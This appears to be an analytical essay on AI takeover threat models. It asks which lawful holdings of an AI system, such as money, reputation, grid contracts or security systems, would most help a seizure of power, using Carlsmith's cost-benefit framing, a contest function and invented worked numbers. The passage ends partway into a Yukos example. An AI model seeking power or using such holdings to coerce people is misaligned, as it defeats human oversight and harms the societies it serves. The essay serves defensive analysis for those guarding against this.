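# Which Lawful Holdings of an AI System Convert Most Readily into Coercive Control

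## Lawful influence held by AI systems and the worry about force

An AI system has influence over any useful thing it directs, such as a bank balance, a fleet of delivery vans or the control software of a power grid, even though the legal owner is a person or a company. The owner gives the system its authority and can, at least in principle, take it back. This influence grows as firms and governments hand over more of their work to AI systems, and it can grow considerably without anyone breaking a law.

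A holding is any single item of an AI system's lawful influence, such as an account balance, a contract or a control room. The worry is that some holdings would help an AI system that later turned to force. Coercive control is the ability to make people or governments comply by force or by a credible threat of serious harm. A seizure is an unlawful attempt to gain such control over a state or over society. A holding's convertibility is how much it would make a seizure easier or more likely to succeed. An investment fund and a contract to maintain a country's air defences might have the same market price, but they would not be equally useful to someone planning a seizure.

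### Directing without owning

Delegated authority is the simplest way for an AI system to direct something it does not own. A firm lets a system approve purchases, screen job applicants or pick suppliers within set limits, and loosens them when the results are good. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to encourage this delegation, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that hand control to AI.

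A company can also run on an AI system's advice. A human director signs every decision, but if she has neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree, her signature records the system's choice. Some contracts name a company as the supplier, but the company's AI schedules the crews, orders the parts and deals with the customer. Some systems operate machines directly. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that AI systems already drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones.

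Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Anthropic owns that code, and its engineers can discard any of it. How much control an AI system gains by writing this much code depends on how closely people read what they accept.

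Legal ownership is a claim that a court will enforce, while working control is the ability to decide how the property is used. The two are often separate. A ship's captain, for example, rarely owns the ship, but the law can handle this because the owner can dismiss the captain and a court can punish him. With an AI system there is no such person, and several US state legislators want to hold the humans behind it responsible. In January 2026 Representative Cody Maynard filed a bill in Oklahoma to deny AI legal personhood, partly so that companies could not shift blame onto their software. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the states where legislators have passed or proposed something similar. The Missouri bill is the most specific about property. According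 to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), it would bar an AI from owning property or serving as a manager or director of a company, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), published in September, describes a proposal that would also stop anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

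Such bills settle who holds title and who is liable. This helps, because a liable owner has a reason to supervise. But a ban on AI directors doesn't stop a human director from approving whatever the system proposes. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper against AI personhood, comes closer to addressing this problem. It discusses "machine corporations" and recommends, among other things, control by natural persons (living human beings, as opposed to companies) and decisions that people can read.

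How easily the owner can overrule the system is a better test of control than who holds title. If the owner can overrule it the same afternoon and business goes on, the owner still has working control, as the law provides. If overruling it means closing a plant for six months while somebody learns how to run it, the owner has much less control than the title suggests.

### Power to do things and power over people

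Bales's distinction between power-to and power-over helps describe what people fear here. Power-to is the capacity to get things done, and money, land, factories and computers all add to it. Power-over is the ability to make other people do what they otherwise would not. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, while the patients gain years to do things of their own. Power-over always involves someone who is subject to it, but it can still be legitimate, as when a coach runs the training of a willing team.

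Bales defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This disempowerment can take the form of domination, which is illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, which is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, with food, shelter and company; or disenfranchisement, which is the loss of humanity's say in where civilisation goes. These forms need not occur together. Bales imagines AI systems that control the rest of the galaxy and leave the Earth to human beings, who live well there but have no part in most of what happens.

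An AI system can gain power without taking it from people. Bales shows that the argument to the contrary confuses two meanings of "power". An AI system has reason to gather power-to (the ability to bring things about) for almost any purpose, but only power-over (control over others) necessarily disempowers people. A large total of AI-held influence therefore doesn't prove coercion. Something further has to turn power-to into power-over, and a holding is highly convertible when little else is needed to do so.

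Bales gives two motives an AI system might have for turning to force, which are to use human labour and to stop humans from shutting it down or building a rival. Both motives weaken if the system is so capable that it neither needs human labour nor is threatened by human interference, so the argument for domination applies most clearly in a middle range of capability, which may not exist. Even in that range, trade may serve both motives better than force. War harms the victor too, and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. On a prominent view, nations that trade with each other also have more to lose by fighting. But according to research Bales draws on, while trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, trade with many partners can raise it, because each partner becomes easier to do without.

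### Losing control without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence that involves no attempt at force. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, a need that disappears if machines do the work more cheaply. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a voice. Firms that replace people with AI gain economic power, which they use to shape policy and public opinion in ways that bring them more. No AI system has to plan any of this. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but lose relative influence over economic decisions. In the severe version, they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities in an economy that no longer produces for them.

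This argument draws on incentives and historical analogy, and it contains more prediction than measurement. The danger it describes is also separate from a seizure of power and has separate remedies. If nobody ever needed force, it would not matter which holdings convert into it. Still, both dangers begin with AI systems in charge of many holdings, some of them convertible into force. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would produce that situation, and any system that later considered force would start from it.

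### When an attempt would be worth making

Many arguments for expecting an AI takeover rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly any goal and that capable agents will therefore tend to seek it. Joe Carlsmith (2024) writes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that people often leave this idea too vague. An agent may find power useful but never seek it because getting it would require too much. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quoted by a commenter on the post, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

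Carlsmith begins with what an agent needs in order to attempt a takeover. It has to make plans, act on them, stick to them, and include takeover among the plans it considers. It also has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and bring about the outcomes it wants. The framework then compares the agent's best takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative. Which one the agent prefers depends on how good it considers the peaceful alternative, how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to the actions required, such as deceiving or killing people, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. One can write the comparison as an inequality and put numbers into it.

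Carlsmith reads the classic argument for AI risk as relying heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. Such a system would face little risk of failure, could choose a route it doesn't object to, and would need only a slight preference for ruling to make the attempt worthwhile. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether the system would choose to take over. Carlsmith considers a hypothetical AI that wants one paperclip and takes over the world to make quite sure it has one. If the attempt carries a 1% chance that people shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the plan looks much less attractive.

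Carlsmith's February 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* divides safeguards into motivation control, which shapes an AI's goals, and option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime by teaching children that it is wrong and making it hard to get away with. Limits on what an AI system may hold are a form of option control. Carlsmith also thinks it may be possible to avoid a single AI that can overpower everyone, but only with the help of other powerful AI systems. People would then depend on those systems too, and those systems might coordinate with each other or act independently.

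A lawful holding affects Carlsmith's comparison in more than one way, and its effects can oppose each other. Wealth improves the peaceful alternative, so a rich agent has more to lose from a failed attempt to seize power, but the same wealth could help pay for one. A contract to run air defences may add only its fee to the peaceful alternative, yet considerably raise the chance of a successful seizure. Automated armed forces are the extreme case, because they can operate without soldiers who might refuse an order. The form of an AI system's holdings therefore matters as well as their size. If the system exchanged cash for the right contracts, the danger could rise even as the total value of its holdings fell.

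### Barnett's case for peaceful accumulation

The researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's post, argued that the peaceful alternative deserves far more weight than people worried about takeover usually give it. An AI that wants a huge number of paperclips could sell its labour and buy them. Violence would bring losses from the fighting and give everyone else, including other AIs that stood to lose, a strong motive to fight back. Others might also discover the plot early, especially if it needed allies. Barnett's argument does not depend on AIs being weak or sharing human values. He also claims that as taking over the world becomes easier, the benefit of doing so can shrink relative to compromise, so even an easy takeover may not be worthwhile. He adds that people's values routinely differ from their neighbours', yet violent attempts to take everything are much rarer than one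 would expect from a simple argument based on differing values.

Barnett's moral judgement matters as much to the dispute as his forecast. If AIs came to own most of the world's wealth by lawfully outcompeting people, he would consider that much better than a violent takeover, and not very bad in itself.

The peaceful route he has in mind requires some legal standing for AIs. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving it to them so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive anyone. The state bills would deny them that standing. In Carlsmith's terms, the effect of the bills is uncertain. An AI that can never own anything has a worse peaceful alternative, which counts in favour of force, but everything it holds belongs to a human who can take it back, which counts against force.

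Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Barnett in the same thread that something can be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary. In his deliberately extreme examples, AI systems might invent an ideology so compelling that people accept starvation to support the robot economy, or might get politicians to legalise heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which then boil the oceans. Barnett answered that he would count boiling the oceans as violent, and as unlawful too if it involved bribery. He added that good-faith persuasion is very hard to tell from propaganda, and conceded that his original comment did not address a lawful handover of control over time.

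A separate comment in the thread, which RobertM addressed to Carlsmith rather than Barnett, points to a more damaging objection. RobertM expects that people who try to steer a capable AI towards harmless plans will get plans that look benign and also "tilt the playing field further in the AI's favor". Barnett's comparison between force and trade may be right at a given time, but each lawful gain changes the terms of the next comparison. An agent that preferred trade when it owned a consultancy might prefer force once it ran the ports. Lawful gains can also discourage force, since the consultancy's profits give the agent something to lose. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the agent has acquired, which neither Barnett nor RobertM discussed.

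### Agents with modest goals

Some agents would have little reason to seize power even if they had the means. An agent's goals are modest if it can achieve them almost fully with limited resources. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One aims to make as much money as possible, with no end date, while the other aims only to give advice on a single trade within the next minute. The adviser needs some data and computing power. Controlling a country would barely improve its advice, and a failed attempt to take control could prevent it from giving any. Short time horizons have a similar effect, because an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has no use for power that takes a year to gain. However, Carlsmith points out that people also want AI to do longer-term work, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

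Modest goals do not fully protect against AI systems seizing control. Bales accepts that if a seizure were easy enough, even agents with narrow goals might agree to carry one out together and divide the gains. An agent that cared about minuscule improvements in its odds of success would always have more to do, however small its task. A large number of modest systems could also collectively crowd people out, even if none of them intended to. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals that extend across long periods and large scales.

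Guarding against a seizure of control is also difficult because an agent's goals are hard to observe. Its holdings, such as a grid contract or a stake in a weapons supplier, do leave records. An agent with modest goals has little use for holdings that don't serve them, so an odd holding might be evidence of other goals, but honest businesses acquire odd holdings too.

### The argument of November 2026

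In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should consent to hand decisions to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch". Later, on 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days after that, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humans will, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it.

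Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding any such view. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* largely reproduces, he called handing governance to AI a terrible idea and argued that the case against autocracy applies to it word for word. He distinguished this from AI that carries out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but he did not reject limits on autonomy in those tasks either. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he thought some uses might have to slow down or pause, and that he regarded Anthropic's approach to automating tasks as much the same as its rivals'.

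Governing people is different from performing tasks, but an AI system's holdings consist of tasks, and some of these can be used to coerce people. Software that balances a power grid doesn't govern anyone, but whoever controls it can gain power over the people who depend on the grid by threatening to stop the service. If Amodei is right that the companies differ little in what they automate, such holdings will keep accumulating regardless of who wins the argument about governance.

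Two questions remain for anyone guarding against a seizure of control. Which lawful holdings would make a seizure easier or more likely to succeed, and by how much compared with money or a good reputation? Would monitoring those holdings give warning in time, or would it mostly flag companies and systems that were planning no such thing?

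## How to measure how readily a holding converts into force

We need a common measure to compare how much an investment fund and a grid contract would each help an AI system seize control. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether any such measure of power exists.

### Whether power in one field works in another

Money is fungible, meaning its owner can use it for almost anything. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory with the proceeds. If power were equally fungible, anyone guarding against a seizure of power would only need to know the total of an AI system's holdings, because the system could exchange any holding for any kind of power.

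In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that power mostly does not work this way. Countries that look strong on paper often fail to get what they want from weaker ones, as the United States did in Vietnam. People usually blame a lack of skill or will, but Baldwin disliked that explanation because it can be used to defend any estimate of strength, however bad. He thought it more useful to suppose that the analyst had counted resources suited to a different task, like those of a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Some resources even become liabilities, since a candidate for mayor who threatened voters with nuclear attack would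 certainly lose.

An estimate of power therefore has to specify who is trying to get whom to do what. Baldwin's later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, separates the scope of power (which behaviour it affects), its domain (how many others it affects) and its weight (how likely it is to work). In a seizure of power, the domain is a state or a whole society, the scope is obedience to whoever carries out the seizure, and the weight is the chance of success.

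Baldwin accepts that some resources are more versatile than others. In his 1979 article he expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank high, though none of them is as widely usable in politics as money is in a market. He recommends assuming that a resource is useful in only one kind of situation unless those who believe it has wider uses produce the evidence.

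Robert Art took the other side in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), which treated military force as useful well beyond the battlefield. He continued the exchange with Baldwin three years later. Truthout's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might* includes a similar argument that markets depend on a political order, which depends partly on who controls the means of coercion, so force can affect trade even when nobody uses it. Art also suggested that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Baldwin replied that this confuses versatility with quantity, since rich people can buy more things than poor people because they have more dollars, not because each dollar buys more.

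Their dispute is mainly about what a state with an army can do with it. Guarding against seizure raises the reverse question of how someone with money, contracts and software can acquire the equivalent of an army. Art could be right that force gets its owner most other things, but that doesn't mean most other things can be turned into force. A general who controls the capital can usually reach the treasury, while a treasurer still has to find soldiers willing to take the capital. Baldwin's starting assumption is therefore safer here, and each kind of holding needs its own evidence. But Art also insisted that leaders form a rough idea of one another's strength without any clean measure, which is a reason not to give up on rough estimates.

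The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), and treated each as resting on its own kind of organisation. He separated military from political power, although many writers combine them, because states have often failed to control all the armed force on their territory. In Mann's terms, a good reputation is mainly a source of ideological power, an investment fund of economic power, a system that issues permits for a ministry of political power, and a fleet of armed drones of military power. Converting a holding means moving from one kind of organisation to another. An investment fund would have to hire people and build a chain of command before it could coerce anyone, whereas a company that guards government buildings already has both.

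### What makes an asset strategic

States that compete with each other face a similar sorting problem, because they cannot give every technology their full attention. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) rank assets by multiplying three factors: economic or military importance, the size of the asset's externalities, and how far those externalities favour one nation over its rivals. Externalities here are effects on the nation that a firm or a branch of the armed forces leaves out of its own calculations. Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, for example, but most nations can easily build or buy them, so Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic.

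They describe three reasons why an asset may be strategic:

- **Cumulative:** early leaders build up advantages that keep others out. Chinese makers of aircraft engines still lagged behind the top producers, despite state support, because development is expensive and the skills take long to learn.
- **Infrastructure:** the benefits spread far beyond the owner. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories grow and wholesalers ship food across the country.
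- **Dependency:** supply is concentrated and there are few substitutes. In the First World War a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives.

Cumulative assets, infrastructure assets and dependency all matter for coercion. A cumulative asset is slow to replace because a newcomer needs the same years of learning. Many people rely on an infrastructure asset, so many people suffer if it stops. Dependency is the easiest to turn into a threat, since the supplier only has to stop supplying.

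Ding and Dafoe ranked assets for a great power that worries about other great powers, and they stress that an asset's rank depends on the strategy of the state concerned. Guarding against a seizure of power from inside the country therefore requires a different ranking. Machine guns drop out of Ding and Dafoe's ranking because rival nations can all get them, but a faction that wants to occupy a parliament only needs to have more of them than the guards on duty.

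### What nuclear inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures what a government could do with the material it has, because it cannot know the government's intentions. The IAEA (2022) defines conversion time in its safeguards glossary as the time needed to turn a nuclear material into the metal components of an explosive device.

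| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds, in unirradiated mixtures, or in scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235 and uranium-233; thorium | 3–12 months |

The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, which is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The amount allows for unavoidable losses in processing.

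| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The conversion times are based on the deliberately strict assumptions that the state already has all the plants it needs, has tested the processes, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. The times exclude transport and final assembly. The agency's analysts also trace the technically plausible steps by which a state could acquire one significant quantity, without judging whether it intends to take them. This approach suits AI systems well, since their goals are at least as hard to observe as a government's.

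The IAEA uses a unit called the effective kilogram, which accounts for the quality of nuclear material because quantity alone can mislead. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, inspectors multiply the mass in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 5% enrichment counts as 2.5 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 90% counts as 810. A measure of AI-held influence needs similar weights, because the market price of a holding is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

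Nobody has figures like these for a grid contract, and a full test would mean causing a blackout. The times for uranium follow from physics, chemistry and long engineering experience, and eight kilograms of plutonium is the same in every country. The conversion time of a grid contract depends on the software, the staff, the season and the spare equipment, and it changes when the operator installs a manual override. Diverted plutonium also leaves a gap in the accounts that inspectors can find, but an AI system could prepare to misuse a contract while performing it perfectly.

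A guard can still use a coarser version of the method by sorting holdings according to whether they would take days, weeks, months or years to convert, and recording the assumptions. Services may also have something like a significant quantity. If a company supplies 5% of a city's water and the other suppliers have 10% to spare, it has little power to threaten the city. It would have that power if it supplied 40%, and the threshold is roughly where its share exceeds the others' spare capacity.

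### Five questions to ask of any holding

Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, complained that foreign policy scholars lacked common concepts for comparing options. An economist judging funds, an engineer judging power stations and a general judging drones would have the same problem unless they asked the same questions about each holding. Five questions seem most useful: how fast the holding converts, how many people have to cooperate, how soon its users could replace it, how soon the state could take it away, and whether it is used to withhold something or to direct force.

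**Conversion time** is the time from the decision to use a holding coercively to the first coercive effect. The people who run the service can estimate it by walking through the steps or timing a drill. As with uranium, the clock should start with all the lawful preparation finished, since an AI system could draw up plans, sign standby contracts and stock spare parts without breaking any law. A common mistake is to take a business's normal pace for its fastest. A company that takes six months to hire guards may be in no hurry. But it is also a mistake to assume the fastest imaginable time for everything. Baldwin criticises planning for the worst case, because preparing for an unlikely disaster can leave a country less able to deal with likelier ones. For example, a state that treated every large bank balance as if it could immediately become an army would have few inspectors left for arms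 depots.

**Human links** are the people whose cooperation the holder needs before the holding has a coercive effect. A guard can count them by tracing an order from the AI system to its result and including everyone who could refuse to pass it on. Each additional person who might refuse lowers the chance that the order gets through. If each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing (an invented figure), the chance that ten people all cooperate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If software replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 81%.

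Organisation charts are a poor guide to this number. They include managers who approve whatever the system proposes, and people who are unlikely to refuse an order because they don't understand what it is for. They also leave out people whose knowledge is indispensable. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters in which the necessary know-how belongs to whole organisations, so a rival could not get it by stealing the blueprints or even by kidnapping the engineers. Refusals are also not independent, because one officer's decision to refuse or obey may lead others to do the same.

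**Replacement time** is how long those who depend on a holding need to find a substitute. The price they pay for the holding is a poor guide to this. Baldwin measures dependence by what a country would have to give up if it went without a good, and his examples of imports that create no dependence are sand, which is easy to buy elsewhere, and caviar, which is easy to do without. A guard should therefore ask customers about their stocks and rival suppliers about their spare capacity. The answers will be too optimistic if each customer assumes that it alone will be looking for a new supplier, because in a crisis they would all be looking at once. The guard should also compare the replacement time with how long customers can last without new supplies. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can't wait a week for a new supplier, but a factory with a month's stock can.

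**Removal time** is how long the state needs to take a holding away from whoever controls it. Freezing a bank account takes little more than an order to the bank. Taking a port away from the AI system that runs it also requires physical access, people who know the work, and a way to keep ships moving in the meantime. Officials who count only the legal step will underestimate removal time. They may also overlook their own dependence on the holding. For example, a government that uses an AI system to dispatch its police may find it hard to send them to disconnect the system.

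Removal time is most useful alongside the other times. If the state can remove a holding faster than its controller can convert it, the state can still prevent the harm, provided it learns of the decision to convert in time. A threat to withhold a service lasts only until users replace the service or the state removes the holding. A holding with a replacement time of 90 days and a removal time of 10 days therefore gives its controller about 10 days of leverage.

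Some holdings allow denial, which means withholding or disabling something others need, as when a port closes. Others allow command, which means directing force at a chosen target, as when armed drones surround a ministry. Denial can make a government give way, but it also hurts people who might have supported the seizure, and it does not stop the army from arriving. Command deserves a higher weight, other things being equal, because it can protect the seizure itself. It is still specific to a task. Someone who commands warships can blockade a coastal capital but cannot govern it from the sea. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020) stress in *Politics by many other means* that forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks have different characteristics, and that the choice between them has political consequences.

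You often can't tell from a contract's title which kind of power the contract gives. A company that maintains a country's military drones appears to have only the power of denial, because it can keep them on the ground. If it also has authority over the software that sets their missions, it has something much closer to command. Denial can also be used against the defenders. Grounding the government's aircraft leaves it with less force to resist with, even though nobody else gains an air force.

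### When a seizure pays

The five answers describe a holding, but they do not tell a guard whether an agent would rather use it for a seizure or keep earning money from it. Carlsmith's comparison between the best takeover plan and the best peaceful alternative helps here, and a short inequality can express it. A seizure pays when

p·S + (1 − p)·F − C > L

where p is the chance of success, S is the value the agent places on succeeding, F is the value it places on failing, C is the cost of the attempt, and L is the value of the lawful alternative. C should include whatever the agent dislikes about the acts required, as well as the resources it uses up. As long as success is better than failure, the chance of success that the agent needs is

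p > (L + C − F) / (S − F)

To find the chance it actually has, one can use a contest function, which is a formula that turns the strength of two sides into a probability of winning:

p = A² / (A² + G²)

A is the holder's usable force and G is the defender's. Sides with equal force each win half the time. Only the ratio of A to G matters, so halving the defender's force helps the holder as much as doubling its own. Squaring the forces increases the stronger side's advantage, so a side with twice its opponent's force wins four times out of five.

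The simplest way to estimate A is to multiply the amount of each holding by a weight and add up the results. The five questions help to set the weights. A holding should get a high weight if it converts quickly, needs few people, is slow to replace, is slow to remove, and gives command.

Adding up power in this way has drawn strong criticism. Baldwin describes a formula by Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, that adds a country's population and territory, economy, and military strength, then multiplies the total by a score for strategy and will. Cline applied it to forty countries and gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units and the United States 35. Baldwin objected that the formula largely ignores what the power is for. The weights proposed here partly meet that objection because they are for one purpose, a seizure, against one defender. They would still have to vary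 by country, and they are not suited to predicting who would win an election or a trade dispute.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. An AI system has either 20 units of wealth, with a weight of 0.1, or 20 units of security systems, with a weight of 2. The defender's force G is 100.

| Holding | A | G | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units of wealth | 2 | 100 | 0.0004 |
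| 20 units of security systems | 40 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 20 units of security systems that also disable half of the defender's force | 40 | 50 | 0.39 |

Let S be 100, F be 0 and C be 5. An agent with a lawful alternative worth 80 needs a chance of success above 0.85 to gain from an attempt, and none of these holdings gives it that. If its lawful alternative is worth only 10, it needs a chance above 0.15. The security systems alone give it slightly less than that, but if they also disable half of the defender's force, the attempt has an expected value of 34 units, more than three times that of the alternative.

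In the example, an agent would need 400 units of wealth to match the 20 units of security systems, and 800 to match systems that also disable half of the defender's force. A guard can therefore express the danger of a holding as the amount of ordinary wealth that would be equally useful in a seizure, which is easier to discuss than a probability.

Punishment for failure deters an agent most when its lawful alternative is poor. Suppose the agent expects a severe punishment, so that F is −50 instead of 0. The agent with the good alternative now needs a 0.90 chance of success instead of 0.85, which makes little difference. The agent with the poor alternative needs 0.43 instead of 0.15, and even the most dangerous holding in the table no longer makes the attempt worthwhile. This assumes the agent minds being punished, which is uncertain for an AI system.

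These results depend on the shape of the contest function as well as on the weights. Without the squares, p = A / (A + G), and the wealth gives a chance of 0.02 while the security systems give 0.29. The security systems then raise the chance about 15 times as much as the wealth does, compared with about 345 times with the squares. Both versions rank the holdings in the same order. No one has the data to choose between the versions for a seizure by an AI system, so a guard can rely on the order more than on the size of the gap.

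### Holdings that multiply each other

The calculation so far just adds the holdings together. An agent with both the wealth and the security systems would have an A of 42 and a chance of about 0.15, barely more than with the security systems alone.

But many things are useful only in combination. Ding and Dafoe give the example of German radar in the Second World War. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to intercept it. The navy had not told the air force about its work on radar, and the country's leaders had set up no liaison between the radar units, the fighter units and the command. The British had less advanced radar but connected it to their fighters, which gave them a working air defence system.

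If holdings multiply, A in the example becomes 2 × 40 = 80, and the chance of success against the full force of 100 rises to 0.39. The product depends on the units chosen, so the pattern matters more than the figure. The chance also grows faster, since doubling both holdings raises it to 0.91 if they multiply but only to 0.41 if they add.

The guard's best response also depends on how the holdings combine. If their effects add, taking away all the wealth lowers the chance only from 0.15 to 0.14, so the guard has to target the security systems, which may be the hardest to remove. If their effects multiply, taking away either holding reduces the chance to zero, so the guard can choose whichever is easier. But multiplication also makes the danger harder to see, because someone who scored each holding separately would give both a zero.

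Most real cases probably lie between the two. A formula for them adds the weighted holdings and a further term, k·h₁·h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the amounts of the two holdings and k measures how much each increases the other's effect. With k at 0.05, A in the example is 62 and the chance is 0.28. Estimating k means asking what each holding lacks and whether the other supplies it. For instance, a warehouse of drones lacks operators, which a data centre might supply.

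### Gans's model of trade and appropriation

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a similar choice between trade and force, but leaves out chance. An AI that wants to make paperclips lives among people whom Gans ranks by strength from 0 to 1. A stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything, and nobody can form a coalition. The stronger side always wins, as it would under the contest function if a very large exponent replaced the squares. An agent with 90% of the defender's force wins 45% of the time with an exponent of 2, 11% of the time with an exponent of 20, and almost never with an exponent of 200.

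Gans's AI begins with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. Let f(s) be the resources of the human at strength s, and c(y) the cost of reaching strength y. The AI chooses y to get the most from

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI's net gain is everything it can take from weaker people, minus the resources it uses to become strong enough to take it. If each extra step in strength brings in more than it uses, so that f(s) is always greater than c′(s), the AI becomes the strongest and takes everything. But it can only use what it has already taken, so the first step must require no resources. Gans mentions persuasion and trade as the usual suggestions for how an AI might take that first step. A lawful holding would serve the same purpose.

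He then reverses the result by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with goals of their own. To gain strength, the paperclip AI would have to build a specialist in gathering power. That specialist would be stronger than its maker and would take its maker's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI foresees this and does not build it. It stays weak, gets what it needs through voluntary trade, and leaves people no worse off.

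In the inequality, S falls to zero because the specialist would keep the winnings. A seizure would then not be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed, even for an agent with a very poor lawful alternative. Unlike Barnett's argument for peace, this one does not depend on trade being a good deal. Gans acknowledges that it fails if an AI can become more powerful by itself while keeping its original goals, and he does not claim to know whether that is possible.

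Lawful holdings weaken the argument further, since Gans's AI starts with no power over anyone. An AI system that already runs a security network under contract does not need to build a specialist in gathering power, because its customers have given it much of the power the specialist would have gathered. Gans's reasoning is therefore least reassuring for the holdings with the highest weights. It may still apply if the network consists of many separate AI systems with different goals. An AI system that wanted to seize power through the network would then need their cooperation, as it would once have needed that of human guards, and any of them strong enough to help might also be strong enough to keep the power for itself.

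## Wealth and reputation as the baseline

An AI system that does well in business will usually gain money and a good name before it gains anything more dangerous. They are therefore the natural baseline for judging a grid contract or a fleet of armed drones. Here are rough answers to the five questions for both:

| Question | Money | A good name |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | Months to years, because it has to buy something else first | Hours or days if armed people already expect others to follow the holder, otherwise years |
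| Human links | Owners, sellers, bankers and everyone the holder hires | Everyone the holder has to persuade |
| Replacement time | Days to months, since other lenders and employers exist | Minutes to find another source of information, much longer to trust it |
| Removal time | Days for a freeze, a year or more for a large company | No court order removes it, but exposure can ruin it quickly |
| Denial or command | Weak denial, no command | Neither directly, though it affects which side people take |

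### Why money converts slowly

Suppose an AI system directs a fund of ten billion dollars and decides to use it for coercion. It can't force anyone to do anything until it has turned the money into guards, equipment or control over a service that people need, and each purchase depends on someone who can refuse. Arms dealers need licences and have to check who their customers are. Banks screen large payments and report suspicious ones. Even willing sellers take months to deliver, and new guards need training and somebody to command them.

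A fund can do some harm faster by withdrawing its money. If a large employer stops paying wages, or a large investor dumps a government's bonds, people suffer within days. But this kind of denial makes a poor threat because its replacement time is short. Other lenders can step in, and a central bank can buy the bonds. The fund also loses money on the sale.

Money that an AI system directs has a separate legal owner, who is a further human link that a billionaire doesn't have. But the money may be spread over hundreds of clients' accounts. Officials would have to work out which accounts to freeze, and a judge might hesitate to freeze the savings of clients who had done nothing wrong.

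### How Russia took Yukos

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. His oil company, Yukos, pumped about a fifth of the country's oil, and he had begun to fund opposition parties. That year Russian officials arrested him and his business partner, Platon Lebedev, on charges of fraud and tax evasion (JURIST, *Europe court rules Russia violated Yukos oil’s rights*, 2011).

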